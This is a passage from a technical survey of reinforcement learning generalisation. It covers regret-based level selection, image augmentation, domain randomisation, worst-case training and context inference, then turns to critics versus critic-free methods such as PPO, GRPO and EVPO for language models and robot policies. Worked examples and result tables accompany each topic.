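Generating tracks at random and replaying those with high estimated regret worked better. Jiang and colleagues improved this method by training the student only on replayed levels and using new random levels only to estimate regret. At equilibrium, if a share $p$ of training comes from replayed levels and returns lie between 0 and 1, the student's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the lowest possible. This bound is zero when all training uses replayed levels, but it rises to 1 when half does, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits,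 the new version beat ordinary prioritised replay, although it trained on only half as much of the data it collected.

### What happens when the regret estimate is wrong

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so replay methods estimate regret with the critic. Positive value loss averages the GAE estimates after replacing negative ones with zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's value, averaged over the episode, from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level.

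Suppose a solved level pays 1 and a failed one pays 0, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, and the critic predicts the same value at every step of a level. The scores are then:

| Level | Critic's value | True regret | Average size of advantage | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
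| Possible but never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The level that the agent always solves ranks first by positive value loss, because the critic undervalues it. The level with the highest true regret scores zero on every estimate, because the agent has never solved it and the critic correctly predicts failure.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found similar errors in JaxNav, where a simulated robot with a laser range sensor has to reach a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. The maximum Monte Carlo score rose slightly with the success rate, and many levels the agent had already mastered had high positive value loss scores. They suspect the cause is poor value estimates, because the robot sees little of its surroundings.

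They also trained an agent using its true failure rate on levels they knew to be solvable, which is close to true regret in this task. The agent did well, so the problem seems to be the regret estimates rather than the idea of using regret.

Sampling for learnability chooses training levels by the agent's success rate instead of a critic's estimates. It tries the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate on a level. This value is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. To test the method, its developers drew 10,000 solvable levels and measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst. Agents trained with sampling for learnability did better on this measure than those trained with earlier methods, although in single-robot navigation all the methods had similar averages over the full set. The method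 needs extra trial runs and applies only to tasks that end in success or failure.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to the critic but look for states where the agent's prospects were better than its final result. In a deterministic environment with exact values,

$$\text{Regret} \ge \max_n\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\Big] - V(s_0).$$

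For example, suppose the value is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.9 after the agent unlocks a door. Ignoring discounting, an agent that repeated the same moves up to that point could expect 0.9, so the regret is at least 0.6. The maximised negative advantage score averages estimates of this kind over the episode.

A critic that overvalues the room behind the door can make an impossible level look promising. The method therefore scores any level the agent has never solved as zero, which also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

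In mazes that sometimes require a key, prioritised replay did very badly with the two older estimates but was the best existing method with the new one. Sampling for learnability also did poorly there, despite its success in JaxNav. The group's own level generator, which builds each maze as the agent explores it, did even better than replay with the new estimate, especially in larger mazes, but took about four times as long to train. All of these maze tests used variants of MiniGrid.

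Another recent estimate, in *TRACED* (2025), is positive value loss plus the weighted error of a model that predicts the next state. The paper proves that adding this term can tighten the worst-case bound on the estimate's error. But the term's ideal weight depends on constants that are usually unknown, and a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate on a given level.

An error in the regret estimate can do more harm when a method also creates new levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such an error can steer a generator towards levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness. In the keys-and-chests game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that biased estimates misled plain replay less than they misled a method that modifies high-scoring levels.

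Generated levels can also differ too much from those the agent will face. Garcin and colleagues addressed this by training a generator to imitate a starting set of levels. In a grid navigation task, their agents' return on held-out levels was 1.2 times that of the next best method. Their method requires a starting set that is representative of the levels the agent will face.

### Augmenting images

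Image augmentation alters what the agent sees, for example by cropping the screen or changing its colours. Unlike level selection, it can use the designer's knowledge of which details don't matter. But simply replacing the recorded images with altered ones causes a problem in PPO, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) explain in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. If $f(s)$ is the altered image, the ratio in PPO's objective becomes

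$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

This ratio should be 1 before the first update, because the policy hasn't changed yet. But suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.8 on the original image and 0.2 on the cropped one. The ratio is then 0.25, as if training had already made the action much less likely. If the action has a negative advantage, PPO's clipping stops the update from lowering the action's probability, so the agent learns nothing from this mistake even if the advantage estimate is accurate.

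Their method, data-regularised actor-critic (DrAC), computes the PPO objective from the original images and adds two penalties:

$$J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid f(s))\big) + \big(V(s)-V(f(s))\big)^2\Big).$$

The first penalty trains the policy to choose the same actions for both images, and the second trains the critic to give both images the same value. The consistency loss for the offline robot arm used the first idea. The ratio and the advantages are now correct for the images the agent saw.

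DrAC averaged 138.1 across the Procgen games, with PPO's test score set to 100 and the best of eight augmentations used for each game. It averaged 126.6 with only the policy penalty and 115.4 with only the value penalty, so regularising both helped. Directly replacing the original images with augmented ones averaged 131.3. Scores varied by about 10 points between runs, so DrAC's average advantage over direct replacement is uncertain. In some games, however, direct replacement prevented PPO from learning a good policy.

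The choice of augmentation made a larger difference. Choosing at random among the eight augmentations during training gave 103.4, while an automatic method that favoured whichever had recently brought higher returns gave 139.7. Augmentation relies on the best action staying the same when the image changes. Flipping a screen from left to right violates this condition unless the left and right actions are swapped too, and removing colour would hide which key fits which lock in a game with coloured keys.

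Researchers who train a method that learns $Q$ on altered images must also choose whether to use altered images to calculate its targets. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares several approaches. RAD uses altered images to train both the actor and the critic. DrQ also uses them to calculate the target values, while later work recommends leaving complex alterations out of the targets.

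### Randomising the dynamics

Domain randomisation varies properties such as friction, mass or motor strength between training episodes, so a designer who doesn't know a real robot's exact properties can train one policy that works across a plausible range. Jiang and colleagues note that methods which adapt this range during training have helped transfer policies from simulation to real robots.

A single policy can work across a range of motor strengths without estimating the strength. Suppose a robot's hand is at position $x$ relative to its target, and a command $u$ moves it by $ku$, where $k$ is the unknown motor strength. The policy $u=-x$ moves the hand to $(1-k)x$. If $k$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, at most 20% of the original distance remains after one step and less than 1% after three.

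Suppose the motor may be wired in reverse, so that $k$ is either 1 or −1. The policy $u=-gx$ leaves an error of $(1-g)x$ with normal wiring and $(1+g)x$ with reversed wiring. Any nonzero $g$ leaves the hand farther from the target in at least one of the two cases, so the only policy of this form that never increases the error is $g=0$, which keeps the hand still.

A critic that learns an average value over all the randomised environments adds noise to the advantages, as a critic shared across many levels does. A simulator can remove this noise by giving the critic the true friction or wiring as input during training.

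### Training for the worst case

Domain randomisation aims for a high average return, whereas a robust Markov decision process prepares for the worst environment in a chosen set. Let $\mathcal P(s,a)$ be the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. The best worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

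The agent picks an action, and the minimum is that action's value under the dynamics in the set that are worst for it. If the real dynamics are in the set and the values are exact, the policy's expected return is at least $V(s)$.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a floor or go around it. Success after crossing is worth 10 and failure is worth 0, while the detour always leads to a state worth 6. There is no immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. On a dry floor the crossing always succeeds, but on a wet floor it succeeds half the time:

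| Action | Dry floor | Wet floor | Worst case | Average if 90% dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.55 |
| Detour | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The robust agent takes the detour. This protects it on wet floors, but if nine floors in ten are dry, it gives up 3.15 on average. Biedenkapp likewise notes that worst-case training makes policies very conservative and lowers their average performance.

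Minimising the largest regret instead favours crossing, whose largest regret is 0.9, on the wet floor. The detour's is 3.6, on the dry floor. A designer who wants to avoid the lowest return will choose the detour, while one who wants to stay close to the best possible return on every floor will choose to cross.

Choosing the set of environments is also difficult. If it is too small, it may exclude the real environment, and the guarantee no longer holds. If it includes an environment where neither action earns anything, both actions have a worst-case value of zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Rutherford and colleagues criticise robust methods for being too conservative and for favouring unsolvable levels, a problem that using regret avoids in principle.

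Even if every environment in the set is realistic, the robust equation can give values that are too low, because it takes the worst dynamics separately at each step. For example, suppose a robot must cross two bridges. In one environment the first bridge fails half the time and the second is safe, and in the other it's the reverse. The robot gets across with a probability of 0.5 in either environment, but the equation combines the unreliable bridge from each and gives 0.25. Requiring the same environment throughout an episode avoids this, but the equation then no longer applies, and finding the best policy is usually much harder.

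Noisy value estimates make the method more pessimistic still, because the minimum has the same bias as Q-learning's maximum, but in the opposite direction.

### Inferring the context

An agent that can find out whether its motors are normal or reversed doesn't have to compromise between the two, and the result of a single command would be enough to tell. To find out, the method of Benad and colleagues encodes a window of recent states, actions and changes of state as eight numbers. A second network, called a hypernetwork, uses these numbers to generate some of the weights in the policy network, the critic network and a network that predicts the next change of state.

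The encoder and the hypernetwork learn only from the prediction error, with no training signal from the policy or the critic, so an error in the value estimates can't directly distort what the agent infers about its environment. The weights that the hypernetwork generates can also reverse the effect of a feature, which suits a reversed motor better than adding the context to the input.

They grouped their tasks by whether a single policy could do well in all contexts, as it often can when only mass or gravity varies. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the training contexts with both kinds of held-out context:

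| Method | One policy can fit all | Contexts need different policies |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent agent with memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| True context given as an input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Inferred context with hypernetwork | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation did nearly as well as the other methods in the first group but far worse in the second. The recurrent agent closed most of that gap without a model of the dynamics, although it used many more parameters than the others. The hypernetwork's further advantage was smaller. In one walking task, domain randomisation was enough, and context information sometimes seemed to reduce performance.

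The representations that led to higher returns contained less information about the context overall. They separated the two motor directions but merged contexts that differed only in mass, for which similar actions worked. An agent needs to infer only the parts of the context that affect which action it should choose.

This method assumes that recent experience reveals the change, so it can't identify a reversed motor before the robot has moved. Errors in the dynamics model can also spread to the policy and the critic. All of these tasks changed the dynamics but not the reward function, so a model trained only to predict movement might miss a change in the goal.

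An agent can also infer the context while monitoring its own safety. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a budget for costs such as collisions. Several critics predict each action's future cost from the agent's recent history, and the method uses the highest prediction. If an action's predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget by 2, its weight falls by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7. After a short period of experience, the method achieved higher returns than a strong existing method on four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower costs on all five.

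A proven bound also limits how much of this safety margin can disappear in one step, but the critics themselves estimate the margin. The bound includes terms for the critics' Bellman error and for the error in predicting the next state. If all the critics underestimate the danger in an unfamiliar environment, even their highest prediction will be too low.

### How well do world models transfer?

A world model predicts what will happen after an action. An agent can use it to generate training data for its value function, as in Dyna-Q. The agent can also plan several steps ahead with the model and use a value estimate for everything after that, as in TD-MPC. If a new environment follows the same rules, the model should in principle still work there.

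Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this in a grid world with four rooms. They trained both algorithms in one room and, without further training, measured each algorithm's one-step prediction error in the others. Actions had the same effects in every room, but the location and the layout of obstacles changed.

When the models received the agent's position and direction, their errors rose in the new rooms, especially for positions far outside the training range. When they received distances to nearby obstacles instead, their errors were much more stable. Models that received both fell in between. A step forward has the same effect in every room, but the models did not learn to ignore the new coordinates. TD-MPC's learned internal features didn't remove the problem either.

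The study is preliminary and doesn't yet test how well a continually trained model transfers, although that is its motivation. Each model trained in only one room, and the experiment measured prediction errors rather than returns. Some errors were unavoidable because a model can't infer where the obstacles are in a new layout from the agent's position alone, whereas the distance readings suited this change unusually well.

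These results matter for value estimates because errors in a planning agent's model and critic combine. Even if the critic is accurate for every real state, the agent can choose the wrong action when the model predicts the wrong state. Training the critic on data generated by a faulty model also gives it faulty targets.

### Is poor exploration the real problem?

In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Yiding Jiang, Zico Kolter and Roberta Raileanu offer a different explanation for poor generalisation. They argue that an agent needs to explore its training environments both to find the best policy for them and to learn things that become useful elsewhere.

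Suppose a Q-learning agent always starts at the left end of a maze and soon finds a short path to the exit. If it mostly follows its highest value estimate, it will spend nearly all of its remaining training on that path. When a new maze puts it in a side corridor, its value estimates there may be wrong because it rarely visited similar states, even if bootstrapping works perfectly and the value network shares no features with an actor.

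Exploration via distributional ensemble (EDE) trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns, and encourages the agent to explore where a lack of data makes it uncertain. This differs from uncertainty about a random reward, which more experience can't remove. A level-selection score based on the size of value errors mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. EDE was the first value-based method to reach the best scores of its time on both Procgen and Crafter, a survival game with generated worlds.

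This result is evidence against the view that value-based agents must generalise badly. It also fits the experiments with passive agents, which did better when their data contained more random actions. However, EDE changes how the agent learns values as well as how it explores, so we can't tell from its overall score how much of the gain comes from exploration. EDE explores during training, whereas ExpGen explores new levels at test time. Exploring during training can't reveal situations that never occur in the training environments.

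### Which method suits which shift?

Jiang and colleagues, who introduced prioritised level replay, report the most comparable Procgen scores for level selection and augmentation. They trained each agent on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps. The scores are averages on new levels, scaled so that PPO with uniform level sampling scores 100. Mixreg augments the data by blending observations, and the version of DrAC used here chooses its augmentations automatically.

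| Method | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| PPO with uniform sampling | 100.0 |
| Mixreg | 113.8 |
| Prioritised level replay | 128.3 |
| DrAC | 129.8 |
| DrAC with prioritised level replay | 176.4 |

Level selection and augmentation helped by about the same amount on their own, and together by more than the sum of their separate gains. But about two thirds of the combined gain came from two games, BigFish and Dodgeball. In Dodgeball, the score was 1.7 with uniform sampling, 1.8 with prioritised replay (level selection), 5.1 with DrAC (augmentation) and 10.3 with both. In FruitBot and Jumper, the combination made almost no difference.

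These scores can't be compared with those for inferred context, which come from different tasks and different learning algorithms. The methods also make different assumptions about how a new environment will differ:

| Approach | What it assumes about new environments | Where value errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Level selection | They resemble levels that the agent can replay or generate | The score may favour mastered, random or impossible levels |
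| Image augmentation | The designer knows which visual changes don't affect the best action | The critic may give different values to equivalent images |
| Domain randomisation | One policy can work across the whole range | A critic without the context learns an average value |
| Worst-case training | The real environment lies within a set chosen in advance | Noise in the estimates makes the minimum too low |
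| Context inference | Recent experience reveals which policy is needed | A critic can still misjudge an unfamiliar context |
| World models | The learned rules remain correct for new observations | Wrong predictions lead to wrong targets or plans |

For new levels from the generator used in training, the evidence favours combining level selection with augmentation. Domain randomisation suits a robot whose mass or friction is uncertain, if one policy can handle the whole range. If the same command can have opposite effects in different contexts, the agent needs memory or another way to infer which context it is in. Worst-case training makes most sense when avoiding a rare failure matters more than the return the agent gives up everywhere else.

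## Do critics help or hurt generalisation in language models and robot policies?

Most researchers now train language models by reinforcement learning without a critic, because a critic can take as much compute to train as the model itself and often gives poor estimates over long answers. A critic still helps when each update has few answers to learn from. The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is mixed. In robot experiments, methods without a critic did better in new scenes than methods with one for some base policies, but worse for another.

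### Text generation as a decision process

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. The value of a half-written answer is then the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

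Each prompt corresponds to a level in Procgen. A critic trained on the same prompt many times can memorise how often the model solves it, much as a Procgen critic can memorise how long a level takes. On a new prompt, the critic has to estimate the model's chance of success from the text alone.

### Why critics err over long answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a language model with PPO on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which usually take a long chain of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. The researchers traced this collapse to two faults in the critic.

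One fault came from initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model, as researchers often do. A reward model is a network trained to score finished answers. It gives unfinished ones low scores, so the estimated value rises as an answer nears its end, even if the chance of success hasn't changed. With no reward before the end, the one-step error is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is positive at most tokens. GAE adds up these errors from each token onward, so the earliest tokens get the most inflated advantages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to favour early tokens and therefore writes shorter answers.

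An error shared by every possible next token cancels out of the average gradient, so that can't be the whole mechanism. The shortening could occur because tokens that bring the answer closer to its end lead to text that the reward model scores higher.

The other fault was that the reward faded on its way back through the answer. When the critic's training targets use $\lambda$ below 1, the final reward $r$ contributes only about

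$$\lambda^{T-t}\, r$$

to the target for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward keeps 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens from the end and about $5\times10^{-23}$ of it 1,000 tokens from the end. Almost everything else in the target is the critic's own estimates, so the early values barely respond to whether the answer was right.

Yuan and colleagues corrected the first fault by training the critic on answers from a fixed policy before the main training began. For the second, they set $\lambda$ to 1 in the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the actor's advantages. Together, the changes raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, and the method needed both. Yuan and colleagues argue that using two values of $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy gradient. However, with the actor's $\lambda$ at 0.95, the critic's errors at later states can still bias the gradient.

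### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

Group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. In the form given by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

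| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer is correct until its last line, and other answers to the same prompt are right, GRPO makes all of its tokens less likely. PPO's critic could in principle give the good steps a positive advantage and the mistake a negative one. When GRPO's sampled answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

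Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. When only one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1.73 in the example. The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division and uses the values in the third column of the table.

GRPO measures its baseline afresh on each prompt, so the baseline cannot extrapolate badly to an unfamiliar one. But the measurement is noisy. For example, if the model solves a problem half the time, the fraction correct among 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.125.

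A larger group makes the baseline more precise but leaves room for fewer prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show what this costs. For a batch of $B$ answers with $m$ answers per prompt and a fixed baseline for each prompt, the gradient's covariance is

$$\frac1B\,\Sigma_w + \frac mB\,\Sigma_b,$$

where $\Sigma_w$ comes from differences between answers to one prompt and $\Sigma_b$ from differences between prompts. With 512 answers, eight per prompt leaves 64 prompts, and the second term is eight times as large as it would be with 512 different prompts. In their measurements, eight answers per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than one, and the difference was greater when the prompts came from several subjects.

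### Batch size and the direction of an update

Comparisons of PPO and GRPO often use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and kept the actor's objective the same for both methods. They asked how closely a batch's gradient aligns with the true policy gradient. The gradient's direction matters more than its size because popular optimisers make the size of an update largely independent of the size of the gradient.

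Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the average estimated gradient and the true one. It is 1 if the estimates point the right way on average and lower if bias turns them aside. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the estimate from one attempt divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The expected cosine for a batch of $B$ attempts is then approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

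As the batch grows, $\nu/B$ goes to zero and the cosine approaches $c$. It never exceeds $c$, because averaging reduces variance but not bias.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 400$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}600$. With 100 attempts per batch, the expected cosine is 0.36 for PPO and 0.24 for GRPO. With 10,000 attempts, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.93 for GRPO. The expected cosines are equal at about 1,730 attempts per batch.

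Wei and colleagues tested the approximation on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it controls a robot. They treated the gradient from about two million attempts as the true gradient. The median error of the predicted cosine was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's after the first 500 updates. PPO had lower noise in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic usually reduced variance but added some bias.

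Long tasks make the noise worse. When total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain policy gradient is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ bounds the average squared size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ at each step. This is only an upper bound, but GRPO's measured noise $\nu$ also rose as episodes went from 5 to 200 steps, from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

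### Where GRPO catches up

The training runs covered the two control tasks, mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, and computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns with a 4-billion-parameter model. PPO used $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes it rely more on the critic. At the first step of a long episode, the observed return gets a weight of about 0.00005 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha = 1.5$.

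The table shows how PPO and GRPO compared as batch size grew. "GRPO from 256" means that GRPO led at a batch size of 256 and at every larger size tested. "Level from 256" means that PPO no longer led at 256 or above, and that the two tied at the largest size.

| Task | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
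| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO leads throughout the largest sizes |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Level from 256 | PPO leads at the largest size | PPO leads at the largest size |
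| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

PPO generally led with small batches. In mathematics, its best version led by 2.7 points with four answers per batch and by 1.9 points with 16. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, but at 2,048 all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so the exact batch size at which PPO's lead disappears is uncertain.

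GRPO overtook PPO most readily when PPO relied heavily on its critic, and usually did no better than match PPO when that reliance was light. In the control tasks, using the critic only as a baseline, with $\lambda$ at 1, gave almost the same scores as $\alpha = 1.5$. The mathematics and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length, so length alone may not explain the later crossover in the terminal tasks.

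Compute use follows a similar pattern. In terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 scored about as well as GRPO with batches of 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic beforehand, but PPO would still use less compute with those included. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

These critics also received information hidden from the actor, such as the reference answer in mathematics or the grading tests in terminal tasks. Near the end of an answer, the mathematics critic explained 97% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 53% for a critic without the extra information. Yet the validation scores of the policies trained with these two critics differed by at most 0.9 points. A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily train a better policy, and the two critics were almost equally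 accurate near the start of an answer.

### A test for whether the critic is helping

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use explained variance to decide during training whether to trust the critic. If $G$ is the return, then

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G-\hat V(s))}{\text{Var}(G)}.$$

Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across states, and $R$ the randomness in the return that remains once the state is known. Then $\text{Var}(G) = P_B + R$ and $\text{Var}(G-\hat V) = P_A + R$, which gives

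$$\text{EV} = \frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+R}.$$

Explained variance is positive when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do. In that case, subtracting the critic's estimate leaves less variance than subtracting the same average in every state.

For example, suppose the chance of success is 0.2 in half the states and 0.8 in the other half. Then $P_B$ is 0.09 and $R$ is 0.16. If the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the explained variance is 0.2 and the critic helps. If their standard deviation is 0.4, the explained variance is −0.28 and a simple average would be better. Even a perfect critic reaches only 0.36, because the rest of the variance is due to chance, so a low positive score doesn't necessarily mean the critic is bad.

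Pan and colleagues also added noise to a trained critic's estimates in FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, which made the policy steadily worse. In both FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, replacing the critic with an average during early training made learning faster and more stable.

Their method, EVPO, uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the average reward of the group otherwise. These are the best validation success rates, in per cent:

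| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the three interactive tasks, and the two were about equal in mathematics. Each score comes from 32 problems attempted 16 times each, so small differences mean little.

The test can miss a constant error and a failure to generalise. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change a variance, so a critic that overvalues every state by 0.5 has the same explained variance as a perfect one. Unless the algorithm re-centres the advantages, that shared error makes the gradient noisier, as it did at the fork. Explained variance also measures fit to the training data, so a critic that predicts returns by memorising its training levels could pass easily even if it doesn't generalise.

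### Small, paired and reasoning critics

A larger critic does not always predict better. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed language model would finish partial answers correctly. The critics' errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between random seeds.

One hypothesis is that an ordinary critic does too little computation, because it reads the text once and immediately outputs a number. Results in complexity theory support this idea, since some value functions appear to need more sequential steps than such a network can take. But the results don't establish that estimating values in ordinary mathematics problems requires that many steps.

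Their alternative, GenAC, writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It also receives the actor's size and recent average reward, because the same partial answer has a different value for a stronger model. GPT-5, a much stronger general model, was a poor critic when the researchers only described the actor to it. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the critic they trained.

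GenAC also picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance. Across six mathematics benchmarks, its actor averaged 51.9%, while PPO with an improved ordinary critic averaged 50.4% and GRPO 50.2%. The gain was uneven, and GenAC used about 2.1 times as much compute per update as standard PPO.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could usefully guide an actor with 8 billion, though not as well as a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, so they made nearly the same mistakes. The group then divided the answers to each prompt between the critics, so that each learned from different evidence about the same problems,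 and their average became a better guide. With this method, a 14-billion-parameter actor trained with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics outperformed one trained with standard PPO.

Choi and colleagues also use a linear model to predict the success rate on a prompt from the actor's hidden states, with almost no extra compute. They sample two answers and compute each answer's baseline from the hidden states of the other, because a baseline that depends on the answer being scored could bias the gradient. On held-out prompts, this predictor was often more accurate than a separate critic as large as the actor. The comparison favours the predictor because its input includes a full answer, while the critic's input is only the prompt. Like GRPO, the method gives a whole answer one advantage, so it doesn't identify which step was wrong.

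### Value errors on unfamiliar problems

Shan and colleagues also tested their critics on problems increasingly unlike the training set. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Test problems | Shift from training | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR mathematics | None | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| MATH-500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 |
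| GPQA, science questions | High | 0.058 | 0.030 |

The reasoning critic was more accurate everywhere, by a larger relative margin on the shifted problems. But neither critic's error rose steadily as the shift grew, and the ordinary critic was more accurate on science questions than on the mathematics it had trained on.

The difficulty of the problems may explain this. If the model fails nearly every AIME problem, almost all true values are close to 0, and a critic that always predicts failure will have a small error. Dividing the error by the variance of the true values on each test set would make the comparison fairer. The tests also used critics saved before the main training, so they don't show how the critics' errors affected the actor on unfamiliar problems.

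### Robot policies in new scenes

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several such models in simulation and tested them with changed images, objects, instructions and robot positions. They looked closely at Flow-SDE, a version of PPO for policies that produce an action by gradually removing noise.

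Late in training, Flow-SDE became less successful in the changed scenes. The researchers then tried fixing the value estimate at zero for every observation. At a similar level of success in familiar scenes, this policy did better in the changed scenes than ordinary Flow-SDE. They suggest that overfitting "may be linked to the critic model".

Fixing the value at zero removes the critic's overfitting, but it also changes the advantages. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, every advantage is zero or positive before any rescaling, and earlier actions in a successful episode get less credit than later ones if $\gamma\lambda$ is below 1. The improvement could come from these changes as well as from removing bad estimates. If the critic's loss also trained features that the policy used, removing it would have changed those features too.

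In their wider comparison, removing the critic isn't better in every case. The comparison includes the critic-free method from *π-StepNFT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which by default labels every step with the episode's outcome. The table gives success rates in per cent for three base policies. WCM is Fei and colleagues' own critic, which replaces the usual one.

| Base policy | Training method | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
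|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | Flow-SDE with ordinary critic | 78.8 | 39.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | π-StepNFT | 79.2 | 50.4 |
| $\pi_0$ | Flow-SDE with WCM | 84.4 | 51.5 |
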